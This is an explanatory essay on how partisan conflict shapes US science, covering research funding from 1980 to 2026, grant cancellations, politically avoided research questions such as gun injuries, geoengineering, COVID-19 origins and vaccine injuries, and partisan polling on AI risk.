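Robert F. Kennedy Jr. promoted vitamin A during the 2025 measles outbreak in Texas, so a scientist who says that it does not prevent measles may sound like his political opponent. Leaving vitamin A off a list of options would look biased, and listing it without saying whether it works could put children at risk. Acting as an honest broker keeps scientists from imposing their values on a decision, but it cannot stop people from hearing a fact as a partisan statement once they associate that fact with a party.

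## What party conflict does to research funding

Party conflict has had little visible effect on total US research spending, at least until 2025. Republican policymakers trust scientists less than Democratic ones do and cite fewer scientific papers, but they did not spend less on research from 1980 to 2020. Party conflict has, however, repeatedly taken money away from particular subjects. A researcher who studies vaccine hesitancy, for example, can lose a grant even in a year when the funding agency's budget stays level.

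### The total budget

Furnas, Fishman and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*, compared federal science funding in years when Republicans held the House, the Senate or the presidency with years when Democrats did. They used the sums that Congress set each year from 1980 to 2020 for 171 budget lines (appropriations accounts) at 27 agencies, and allowed for the size of the whole federal budget. They defined science broadly, including weapons research, labour statistics and parts of the census as well as the NIH, the NSF and NASA.

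The average account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans controlled the House, and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes there, so the majority usually has to bargain with the other party. Defence spending does not explain the whole pattern, because the NIH also received significantly more under a Republican House. The Department of Energy seemed to receive less, perhaps because Democrats care more about renewable energy.

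These estimates are uncertain. When the researchers also allowed for inflation, unemployment, the deficit and several other influences, the differences stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant. Control of the House changed only four times in the forty years studied, so anything else that happened under one majority can look like an effect of party. For example, Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 with support from both parties, while Republicans held the House. The data also leave out emergency spending such as the 2009 stimulus, in which a Democratic Congress gave the NIH about $10 billion.

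Another reason for caution is how large the total effect would be. An extra $150 million for each of 171 accounts comes to about $26 billion a year, more than a tenth of all the science spending in the study. That is a lot to attribute to a change of majority in one chamber, and the researchers warn against reading much into the size of their estimates. Their study is good evidence that Republicans had not been holding down science spending for decades, but much weaker evidence that electing a Republican House raises research spending.

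Furnas and colleagues suggest that Democrats may have had more competing uses for the money, such as health care and education, or that Republicans may have liked research spending because so much of it goes to private firms. They do not expect the pattern to continue. Their method works poorly for the years after 2010, and Republican policymakers' trust in scientists has declined. In Kellogg Insight's *Which Political Party Provides More Funding for Science?* (2025), Furnas called the cuts that Republicans made or proposed in early 2025 "a really strong break" with the past.

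The team also looked at grants from 103 federal funders between 1952 and 2019, and found that each field's share hardly depended on which party controlled Congress. But the fields were as broad as "medical and health sciences" and "earth sciences", so this result could miss cuts to subjects the parties disagree about. If the NIH ended every grant on vaccine hesitancy and spent the money on cancer, the share for medical science would not change.

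### Political science in 2013

Congress can restrict research on one subject while leaving the rest of an agency's budget alone, as it did for decades with gun injury research. House Republicans tried three times between 2009 and 2012 to cut or end the NSF's funding for political science. Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, also wanted that funding to stop, and in March 2013 he attached an amendment to a bill that funded the whole government. The amendment barred the NSF from funding political science unless the agency's director certified a project as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States".

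The programme cost about $11 million a year, according to the journal Science (2013), or less than 0.2% of the NSF's budget. Coburn's spokesman said the subject deserved less public money than sciences that make the country more competitive, and that studying Senate procedure did nothing for a veteran who had lost a limb.

Democrats controlled the Senate and could have resisted. The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013) describes how Coburn first proposed to abolish the programme and give most of its money to cancer research. Barbara Mikulski, the Democrat in charge of the bill, then accepted a softer version, and another Democrat, Mark Begich of Alaska, cosponsored it. Some of the critics were Republican appointees, including Arden Bement, who had run the NSF under George W. Bush. The idea came from Republicans, but it became law because few senators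 in either party thought $11 million was worth fighting over in a bill that kept the government open.

The NSF responded by adding a second review panel to apply Coburn's criteria, Science (2013) reported that June. In July it cancelled one of its two yearly calls for political science proposals, citing budget uncertainty, but political scientists quoted in Scientific American's *NSF Cancels Political Science Funding* (2013) blamed the new law. Congress dropped the restriction in January 2014, according to AERA's *Appropriations Bill Restores Some Education Research Funding, Drops “Coburn Amendment”* (2014).

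*2013 and 2014 National Science Foundation Political Science Program Awards* (2015) records eight regular awards in the 2013 financial year and 33 in 2014. Much of the loss in 2013 was a delay, because the NSF pushed some of that year's awards into 2014. The programme spent about $9.7 million in 2014, close to its usual level. But award totals don't include researchers who never applied. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist at Harvard, told Scientific American that she would skip the January 2014 round because her project on negotiation would not qualify. Congress lifted the rule that month.

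### Cancelled grants and contracts

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration cancelled grants that agencies had already awarded, which was faster than waiting for Congress to change a budget.

In March 2025 the NIH began to end or cut back more than 40 grants on why people hesitate to get vaccinated and how to change their minds. It told researchers in letters that such work was no longer a priority. The NSF gave a similar reason when it started cancelling grants in April, and by June it had ended more than 100 projects related to climate change, according to a count in *MIT Technology Review*. The projects included work on cleaner fuels and on measuring methane. The administration also dismissed the nearly 400 scientists who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, a report that federal law requires.

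On 5 August 2025 Kennedy's health department announced that it was ending 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. These vaccines carry instructions that let the body's cells make a harmless piece of a virus, and most Americans vaccinated against COVID-19 had received one. Kennedy said the data showed that they "fail to protect effectively" against infections such as COVID-19 and flu, and that the money would go to safer vaccines that kept working as viruses mutated. Protection against catching COVID-19 does fade within months, but the vaccines protect much better against severe illness and death, which is the main reason for giving them. Manufacturers can also redesign them within weeks, so they are especially useful at the start of a pandemic.

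Party affected the choice of projects most openly at the Department of Energy. In October 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, announced the cancellation of nearly $8 billion for what he called the left's climate agenda and listed the 16 states where the projects were, all of which had voted for Kamala Harris. The department said it made such cancellations because the funding "no longer effectuates program goals or agency priorities" (Zhang, 2026, *Multiple science agencies escape Trump’s proposed cuts*). Much of the money was for building and demonstrating technology rather than laboratory research, so the cancellations are an imperfect guide to what happens to scientists.

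Courts gave researchers only part of what they wanted. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge appointed by Ronald Reagan, ruled that the NIH had broken the law by cancelling hundreds of grants without a reasoned explanation. That August the Supreme Court decided by 5 votes to 4 that he probably had no power to restore the grants, worth about $783 million. Under that decision, researchers would have to claim the money in a separate court for disputes over government contracts. A different majority of five left in place his ruling against the policy behind the cancellations.

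In January 2026 another judge, Amit Mehta, ruled in a case covering only seven grants that the Department of Energy had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by choosing which grants to cancel based on how states had voted. Researchers did better against agencies' attempts to cap payments to universities for buildings, equipment and other shared costs. Courts had rejected every cap by the time of Zhang's report in February 2026.

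It is unclear how many of these decisions the agencies made themselves. AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (November 2026), a bulletin for biologists, noted the release of records showing that the White House and the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting team, were involved in the NSF's cancellations.

### What Congress restored

The White House also proposed very large cuts to the science agencies' 2026 budgets. Congress rejected most of them, although Republicans controlled both chambers. The final figures in the table come from Zhang and compare each budget with the previous year's.

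| Agency or programme | White House proposal | Final 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | −57% | −3.4% |
| NIH | −40% | Nearly level |
| NASA science | −47% | −1.1% |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | −14% | +1.9% |

Congress protected some subjects too. It refused to end the climate and ocean research programmes of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service. It also barred the NSF from cutting any directorate, a division that covers a broad field, by more than 5% from its 2024 level. In a report accompanying the law, legislators told the Department of Energy to stop cancelling grants merely because its priorities had changed. Agencies usually follow such reports, though the reports are less binding than the law. These measures did not require Kennedy to revive the mRNA projects.

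An agency can receive its full budget and still support fewer scientists. In 2025 the NIH began paying for more of its grants in advance instead of year by year. With $3 million, it could start six five-year grants by paying $500,000 a year for each, or only one by paying the full $2.5 million in advance. Paying early frees money in later years, but fewer projects begin in the meantime. At the NSF, officials cut the budgets of hundreds of programmes in 2026, even though Congress had kept the agency's research account level (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%*). The administration had removed the NSF's entire governing board that April.

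The hardest test of Congress's protection of research funding is the NSF's directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences, which would close under the White House's April 2026 budget proposal. The directorate pays for 64% of American social science research, according to Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*. The NSF has long supported the General Social Survey, the source of the fifty-year record of Americans' confidence in scientists.

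According to FABBS, a federation of behavioural science societies, NSF leaders told staff about the closure within hours of the proposal and gave no meaningful public justification (FABBS, 2026, *NSF Taking Steps to Diminish, if not Dismantle, SBE Directorate*). By May the directorate had made almost no research awards that year (Clancy, 2026, *Social science at the NSF*). In August the agency announced $1.5 billion of new funding opportunities, none of them from this directorate (McMurray, 2026, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*).

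If the directorate spent almost nothing in 2026, the NSF broke the 5% limit, but payments on older grants may have kept the directorate's spending up. Researchers and university staff sued in November, arguing that the agency had acted alone and broken the law on how agencies make decisions (Spitalniak, 2026, *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit*).

### The 2027 budget

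For 2027 the White House again asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half. AIP, a physics organisation, reports that the request would cut 58% from most of the geosciences directorate, which funds much of the agency's climate research. It would also cut 43% from the technology and innovation directorate, so subjects that divide the parties were not the only targets.

The House and Senate have responded differently, so the argument over total spending is partly among Republicans. A House committee approved a smaller cut by 32 votes to 28, along party lines (ASME, *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*). Its bill would take 20% from the NSF and 17% from NASA's science programmes. On 12 November the Senate's committee, also led by Republicans, published drafts that would give both a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*).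 Senators have also proposed $500 million more for the NIH (AIBS, *Latest Public Policy Report*, 30 November 2026).

Congress had not settled the matter as of 5 December 2026. Agencies were running on their 2026 funding levels until 11 December, under an extension that passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Harvard University's *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026)). A temporary block on a White House rule that would change how agencies handle grants was due to expire the same day. That rule could matter more than total funding to a scientist with a grant on a disputed subject.

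### When the friendly party is in power

A subject associated with one party can also gain money when its supporters win. Under Biden, the NIH started a programme on climate change and health, and Congress gave it $40 million a year. Under Trump, the NIH put $50 million into research on the causes of autism, a subject Kennedy had pursued for decades. His department also committed $500 million to vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses a few months before it cancelled a similar amount of mRNA work. Officials moved vaccine research towards a method they preferred, and its total funding fell by less than the amount they cancelled.

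Artificial intelligence research has gained federal support while climate research has lost it. Kennedy and Kikuchi describe the Trump administration moving its research priorities from climate to AI, and in November 2025 Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build a national system for using AI in science. In the final 2026 budget, advanced computing received the largest percentage increase in the department's Office of Science, 7.7%. Members of both parties in Congress voted for that increase, and presidents favour some fields whether or not the parties disagree about them, so the shift does not make AI a Republican subject.

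A president who opposes a field of research does not always succeed in cutting its funding. In his first term, Trump repeatedly proposed abolishing ARPA-E, an agency that pays for risky energy research, but Congress raised its budget from about $306 million in 2017 to $425 million in 2020. In his second term, however, officials cancelled existing grants, which they could do without asking Congress first.

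Funding that rises and falls with the party in power harms research even when the average amount is sufficient. Suppose a study needs $1 million a year for eight years and produces nothing useful unless it finishes. If one party gives it $2 million a year for four years and the next gives it nothing, the study receives the full $8 million but can use only half of it on schedule, and its staff will probably have left by the fifth year. A laboratory may be able to store samples and start again, but researchers cannot go back to measure the methane they missed, or simply resume a vaccine trial that stopped halfway.

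When the federal government restricts research funding, scientists can turn to states and foundations. In 2001 George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, another subject that divides left and right, to cell lines that already existed. Barack Obama lifted the limit in 2009. In between, Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for the research, and some scientists moved there. States may replace federal money again. In November 2026 California's voters approved $8.4 billion for research on the immune system, according to AIBS. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, agreed to pay for part of Moderna's work on a bird flu vaccine after the health department cancelled the company's contract in May 2025.

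Other funding cannot always replace lost government money. States tend to fund research only within their borders, and CEPI offered Moderna far less than the federal contract had. Private money did not save European research on genetically modified crops, because companies left along with their customers. Little direct evidence shows how repeated changes of government affect a field, since administrations before 2025 seldom cancelled grants in large numbers. We can therefore only guess how much researchers will trust a Democratic administration's promises to restore climate or vaccine funding, but those who have lost a grant halfway through have good reason to choose a safer subject next time.

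### What voters want

Cuts to total research spending do not reflect what most voters say they want. In Pew's October 2025 survey, 93% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans said government investment in research is usually worthwhile. This 17-point gap is smaller than the 25-point gap between the parties in confidence in scientists. The share of all adults who consider such spending worthwhile has risen six points since 2023, to 84%. Kennedy and Kikuchi attribute the rise to growing support among Republicans, which came during a period when a Republican president proposed the deepest cuts in decades.

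But the question mentions neither taxes nor other uses of the money, so respondents can call research worthwhile without weighing it against either. Most Republicans also think private investment alone would be enough for scientific progress, whereas 79% of Democrats call government investment essential. A Republican who values research but expects companies to pay for it may not mind much if Congress spends less.

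Broad support for science spending gives little protection to studies of vaccine hesitancy or climate change, because someone can favour that spending and still want the government to stop paying for research on those subjects. Politicians who cancel such studies risk offending far fewer of their own voters than they would by closing a cancer laboratory.

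## Research questions that became hard to ask

An untouchable question is one that scientists could study but avoid, or cannot get funded or published, because of its political associations. A law or budget rule may forbid agencies to pay for the work. Even without such a rule, a funder may avoid it for fear of angering politicians. Colleagues may disapprove of anyone who studies the question, and scientists may fear that the answer will help the political side they oppose. Unlike a cancelled grant, a study that nobody dared to propose leaves almost no record.

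*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023) argues that democratic governments rarely censor science and that much of the pressure comes from other scientists, who often mean well. For example, a head of department may warn a young researcher off a subject to protect the researcher's career. Some of the paper's 39 authors work for groups that campaign for free speech at universities. The paper also predates the federal grant cancellations of 2025, which make its claim about governments look weaker.

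### Avoidance or lack of interest

Scientists leave most possible questions unstudied for ordinary reasons, such as that the answer seems trivial or nobody has a good way to find it. To blame politics for a neglected question, researchers need some idea of whether scientists would have studied it without the political conflict.

One way to detect avoided research is to compare a subject's funding with that of other subjects of similar importance. In 2017 David Stark and Nigam Shah used the number of deaths from each of the 30 leading causes of death in the United States to predict how much research money it would receive. Gun violence received about $22 million, or 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion. But falls received even less relative to the deaths they caused, and no party objects to research on falls, so a shortfall is a reason to suspect avoidance but doesn't prove it.

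Comparing decisions on matched proposals gives better evidence of political bias than scientists' accounts of their own rejections. Clark and colleagues describe a study by Stephen Ceci's team, which found that ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but did not apply them consistently. An applicant who saw only one rejection letter could not have detected this, and a scientist whose weak paper was rightly rejected may sincerely blame politics.

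### Gun injuries

In 1996 Congress added a sentence to the CDC's budget law that barred the agency from using injury prevention money "to advocate or promote gun control". Jay Dickey, the Arkansas Republican who proposed it, accused the CDC of an "emotional antigun agenda". Congress has renewed the Dickey Amendment every year since.

The sentence does not mention research, whereas another rule in the same annual law forbids spending federal health money on research that destroys human embryos. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the National Rifle Association magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, is therefore right that Congress never banned the study of gun misuse. The article also says that the CDC and the scientists it funded had campaigned for gun control for over a decade. That claim is harder to judge, but Mark Rosenberg, who ran the CDC's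 injury centre, told a reporter in 1994 that he wanted Americans to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes.

Money did more than the amendment's wording to limit the research. Congress also told the CDC to spend $2.6 million on traumatic brain injuries, the same amount it had reportedly spent on gun research the year before (Schwartz 2019, *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders*). CDC officials later told government auditors that they had read the amendment as a ban on advocacy only. They had limited gun research anyway, because they had lost the money and learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. By 2012 the agency was spending about $100,000 a year on the subject, according to the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns.

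The NIH came under nearly the same restriction in 2011 but told the auditors that it did not find the wording as limiting. Congress had already punished the more cautious agency. Some research also continued at the Department of Justice.

Politicians tried to reassure the CDC that it could study gun violence. President Obama told it in 2013 to research the causes, and in 2018 Congress noted that it had the authority to do so. A Democratic representative said the 2018 language essentially repealed the amendment, but researchers told PolitiFact that this went too far. The main change came in December 2019, when Congress provided $25 million for 2020, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. Research resumed even though the wording that had supposedly stopped it was still in force. The Verge (2019) reported that Democrats had asked for twice as much money. The CDC's half was roughly three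 times what it had spent before the amendment, adjusted for inflation.

The funding has continued so far. *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026), by COSSA, an association of social science organisations, records $12.5 million for each agency, although both the White House and the House bill had proposed nothing for the CDC's share. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* reports that House Republicans had also proposed a ban on certain research into gunshot injuries. The Dickey Amendment was never such a ban, and Congress left the proposal out.

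But an agency needs staff as well as money. In October 2025 the CDC's injury centre had about 250 of its roughly 700 staff left, an anonymous source told Axios (*CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo*, 2025). Researchers also cannot recover the lost decades. Dickey came to regret the result, as Lockwood (2018) recounted in the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*.

### A list of grants

Scientists can become cautious even when nobody loses funding. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. That October, Republicans questioned the NIH's director about ten grants. A congressional employee then mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had compiled. Republicans apologised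 and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The agency reviewed every grant on it, defended them all and withdrew none.

Three years later, the sociologist Joanna Kempner surveyed the 162 scientists involved, and 82 of them, or 51%, replied (Kempner, 2008, *The Chilling Effect*).

| Response to the controversy | Share of the 82 |
|---|---|
| Removed controversial words from later NIH applications | 51% |
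| Became more likely to seek money outside the NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or did not renew it | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less sensitive | 7% |
| Made a major career change | 5% (four people) |

Most of the scientists who removed words thought the change was cosmetic. One wrote that they no longer studied sex workers but "women at risk". NIH staff often recommended such changes, and a few scientists said the advice sometimes amounted to telling them to do a different project. NIH gave this advice out of caution, since it was defending the grants in public. Scientists also dropped topics, including condom use, abortion and the sexual health of teenagers.

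To separate avoidance from ordinary changes of interest, Kempner counted a decision as self-censorship only if the scientist blamed the controversy. The result therefore depends on how well people remembered their motives two or three years later, and she acknowledged that it could not prove cause. The replies may also be unrepresentative. Three people refused an invitation because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were enthusiastic. If none of the 80 who did not reply had dropped or reframed a study, the share for the whole group would be about 12% instead of 24%. Even 12% is a lot, given that nobody lost a grant because of the controversy.

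The pressure also made some people more determined. About 10% said they felt pride when they saw their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anger and anxiety. Some of those who felt pride changed their applications too. These edits make the damage hard to measure, because a search of grant titles for "homosexual" or "needle exchange" will now find fewer grants whether or not the research has stopped.

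### Adapting to climate change, and cooling the planet

Adaptation means living with a changed climate, for example by building sea walls or planting crops that survive drought. Many environmentalists used to treat it as surrender, fearing that discussing it would weaken the case for cutting emissions. In his 1992 bestseller, Al Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness. Roger Pielke Jr., Daniel Sarewitz and two colleagues described this attitude in a 2007 *Nature* article, "Lifting the taboo on adaptation".

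Pielke and colleagues argued that the taboo hid dangers that emissions cuts could not remove. Around Manila Bay in the Philippines, climate change was raising the sea by 1 to 3 millimetres a year. Groundwater pumping was lowering the land by several centimetres a year or more, so a government that thought only about emissions would miss most of its flood risk.

Their article gave examples rather than a count of missing studies, and "taboo" may be too strong. The 1992 UN climate convention committed countries to prepare for adaptation, and a US National Academies panel had studied it by then. Researchers also had little reason to plan for local effects that climate models could not yet predict. But disapproval does seem to have delayed research on adaptation, and Gore later conceded that he had been wrong not to support both adaptation and emissions cuts. By 2007 the disapproval was fading,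 because some warming had become unavoidable and poorer countries wanted help with it.

Solar geoengineering has met stronger resistance. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. When the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen wrote an essay in 2006 calling for research, some colleagues urged him not to publish it. They worried, as opponents of adaptation had, that people would see geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions.

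Harvard researchers planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 to test equipment for a later experiment on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The flight would have released no particles. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected, and the researchers called it off. Harvard ended the project in 2024. In 2022, more than 60 scholars had asked governments to ban outdoor experiments and to refuse public money for developing the technology. They argued mainly that no fair system exists for deciding how much to cool the planet.

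The US National Academies took the other side in 2021 and recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years. Congress has provided far less.

Republican-led states then banned the practice for different reasons, Tennessee in 2024 and Florida and Louisiana in 2025. Many supporters of these laws believed that aircraft were already spraying chemicals in secret. Under Florida's law, releasing substances to change the weather or the sunlight is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Scientists who wanted to study the subject had few political allies, because the left distrusted it as an excuse for oil companies and the right had come to distrust it as a government plot.

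Some of the work has moved elsewhere. In 2025 ARIA, a British government agency, committed about £57 million to research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor tests. The start-up Stardust raised $60 million from private investors that year. As with genetically modified crops, hostility may push out public scientists before it pushes out companies.

### Where COVID-19 came from

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The letter did not distinguish between a deliberately built weapon and an accident at a laboratory studying natural viruses. Peter Daszak, who organised the letter, led a group that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* did not publish a fuller disclosure until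 June 2021.

Party politics made it harder to ask whether the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In April 2020 President Trump said he had seen evidence that it came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but he did not produce it. Many journalists treated the idea as a Republican conspiracy theory. The biologist Alina Chan later told NBC News that scientists had not publicly called for an investigation because they were afraid of being associated with Trump or becoming a tool for racists. In May 2021 she and 17 other scientists called for one in a letter in *Science*, in which they described both a natural origin and a laboratory accident as viable.

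Chan supports the laboratory hypothesis, but other evidence also suggests that some scientists were less certain in private than in public. In March 2020 five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory scenario was plausible. Messages that a House committee released in 2023 show that some of them had thought an escape quite likely a few weeks earlier. The virologists say that new evidence changed their minds, but the messages also show them worrying about the political consequences, so it is hard to tell how much each consideration mattered.

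None of this shows where the virus came from. The best evidence for a natural origin is that many of the earliest known patients lived near or had visited the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Swabs from stalls there contained both the virus and genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. However, nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and officials may have looked for early cases mainly around it.

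The case for an accident rests on the institute's location and work. The institute collected bat coronaviruses and did some experiments under modest safety precautions. In 2018 it was a partner in an American grant proposal to give such viruses a feature that the pandemic virus also has. The funder rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the institute held the pandemic virus or a close enough ancestor before the outbreak.

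Specialists mostly favour a natural origin for Covid-19. In a survey of 168 experts that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, respondents on average gave a 77% probability to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. In June 2025 a World Health Organization panel also thought the available evidence pointed towards animals, but complained that China had not shared the data needed to rule out an accident. US intelligence agencies are divided, and most have low confidence in their conclusions. The CIA came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025.

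In April 2025 the White House replaced the government's COVID-19 information site with a page presenting a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. Voters in both parties had already come to favor that explanation. In a 2023 poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought the virus had probably or definitely come from a laboratory in China.

The early condemnation probably delayed open discussion by about a year. Investigators may not have lost much evidence to the delay, because the market's animals were gone by January 2020 and China controlled the laboratory's records. The damage to experts' credibility is clearer, since someone who learned in 2021 that experts had dismissed an open question had good reason to trust their next confident statement less.

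### What professors keep to themselves

In late 2021, Cory Clark led a survey of psychology professors at leading American universities, reported in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024). Of the 4,603 professors invited, 470 (about 10%) answered at least some questions. They read ten controversial statements, mostly about race, sex and discrimination, and said how reluctant they would be to share their views on them at a conference or in another professional setting.

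Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. More conservative professors were more reluctant on every statement, though 93% of professors placed themselves at or to the left of the political midpoint. Professors who believed a statement was true were usually more reluctant than those who thought it false. The exception was the statement that academia discriminates against Black people, where the doubters were more reluctant. If only one side speaks, outsiders may think that scientists agree when they don't.

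Professors with permanent posts reported about as much self-censorship as the others (an average of 40.0 versus 40.6). Professors feared attacks on social media (64) and ostracism (55) much more than dismissal (18), and a permanent post protects only against dismissal. Few wanted to discourage research on any of the ten statements, and most felt contempt for colleagues who campaign to retract papers on moral grounds, so a small group of hostile colleagues may be frightening a tolerant majority.

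The low response rate makes the averages uncertain. People with strong feelings about censorship had more reason to answer, while the most fearful may have stayed away. The respondents resembled the wider group in age, sex, rank and politics, but they may still have differed in how afraid they were. The survey also measured reluctance to state a belief, whereas Kempner asked whether scientists had changed what they studied, which is closer to showing that a question had become untouchable.

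### Vaccine injuries

A party in power can also promote questions that specialists avoid or consider closed. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out every possible link. No set of studies could meet that standard, because researchers can only show that any effect is too small for their studies to detect, as they have done in large studies of the measles vaccine.

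Kennedy's health department announced a wider programme on vaccine injuries on 8 October 2026. *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a new NIH clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects. Electronic health records will also have to capture health problems linked to vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*.

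Vaccine injuries are a legitimate research subject. In 1999, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants, the CDC recommended postponing further doses of RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus. Researchers compared vaccinated infants with unvaccinated ones and confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine. COVID-19 vaccines have also caused rare injuries, including heart inflammation in young men.

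The government argues that doctors have ignored some patients. In *Statement from NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya*, Bhattacharya and Powers (2026) say that many people who reported serious problems after vaccination felt dismissed, and promise that researchers will follow the evidence and report uncertainties. The clinic expects to start its study before the end of 2026 and to enrol several hundred people at first, including some with long-term symptoms after infections. Bhattacharya has also faced disapproval from colleagues. In 2020, when he called for an end to lockdowns for most people, the NIH director at the time privately asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal.

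Scientists may have handled the subject nervously. Avindra Nath, an NIH neurologist who had examined people with lasting symptoms after COVID-19 vaccination, told *Science* in 2022 that researchers must be very careful before blaming a vaccine because the implications were huge. That is sensible advice about evidence, but it could also discourage a younger scientist from investigating.

Critics object mainly to the method. Jake Scott, a doctor writing in CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, supports easier reporting but argues that the payments and the clinic will bring in claims of injury without anyone checking them. Gorski (2026), a surgeon and longtime critic of the anti-vaccine movement, says in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 13)* that the clinic's purpose is to produce evidence that justifies eliminating vaccines. He is guessing at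 motives, although Kennedy's record makes the guess reasonable.

A simple calculation shows why Scott is worried. Suppose that one in 1,000 people develops a chronic illness each year, whether vaccinated or not. If 10 million people receive a vaccine, about 1,150 of them will develop the illness within six weeks by coincidence. A clinic could fill all its places with these patients, all of whom sincerely believe the vaccine made them ill. To detect a real effect, researchers would need to compare how often the illness occurs in vaccinated people and in similar unvaccinated people.

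Studying only sick people can still be useful. In 2021 European doctors found unusual antibodies in patients with blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, which helped explain how the vaccine had harmed them. The clinic could make a similar discovery. Its results will be most believable if its researchers also publish the cases in which they conclude a vaccine was not to blame.

### When avoidance is reasonable

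Scientists sometimes have good reasons not to pursue a question. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975, agreed on safety rules and resumed most of the work. They stated their reasons publicly, and the danger came from the experiments. The *Lancet* letter, by contrast, discouraged people from considering an explanation that could have been investigated without endangering anyone.

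Studying a question again after it has been answered can also waste money. Scientists who decline to run another study of the measles vaccine and autism may think that the existing studies make a different result very unlikely, and that the same money could test ideas with a better chance of explaining autism. Their decision doesn't necessarily mean they are afraid of the result.

The hardest cases are honest findings that might lead people to do harm. Clark, Jussim and colleagues accept that suppressing research may sometimes do more good than harm, but complain that scientists rarely measure either. In the 2021 survey, about 42% of psychologists said that nobody should ever suppress findings in social science, and 34% would accept suppression only with evidence that nothing else could prevent the harm. Another 18% would accept it with clear evidence of harm, and 7% would accept it on weaker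 evidence.

Researchers can test some of these fears. Opponents of solar geoengineering expect that learning about it will make people care less about climate change. In an experiment published in 2015, Kahan and several colleagues gave about 3,000 Americans and Britons a study on the dangers of warming. Beforehand, some had read about geoengineering and others about stricter limits on emissions. Those who had read about geoengineering were less divided over whether the study was valid, and slightly more concerned about climate change. This suggests that avoiding the subject may have kept some conservatives from hearing about a remedy that would have made the problem easier to accept. The experiment cannot show what governments would do if they had a cheap way to cool the planet, which is the more serious worry.

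## How far AI risk has become a party question

Until 2025, Republicans were about as worried about AI as Democrats, or more worried. By autumn 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on several measures, and President Trump was attacking people who predicted disaster. Voters are therefore partly divided by party on AI risk. Politicians are less clearly divided by party, because members of each party still disagree with one another.

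### How worried each party's voters are

In an August 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Pew Research Center has asked a milder question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew (2025). By June 2025 the gap had closed, according to a copy of Pew's summary in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026).

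The signs of a new party divide come mostly from September 2026. A survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that 22-point gap is six or seven points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap on how serious the risks are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found a much smaller gap that summer, when it asked whether AI's effect on the country over ten years would be good or bad (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

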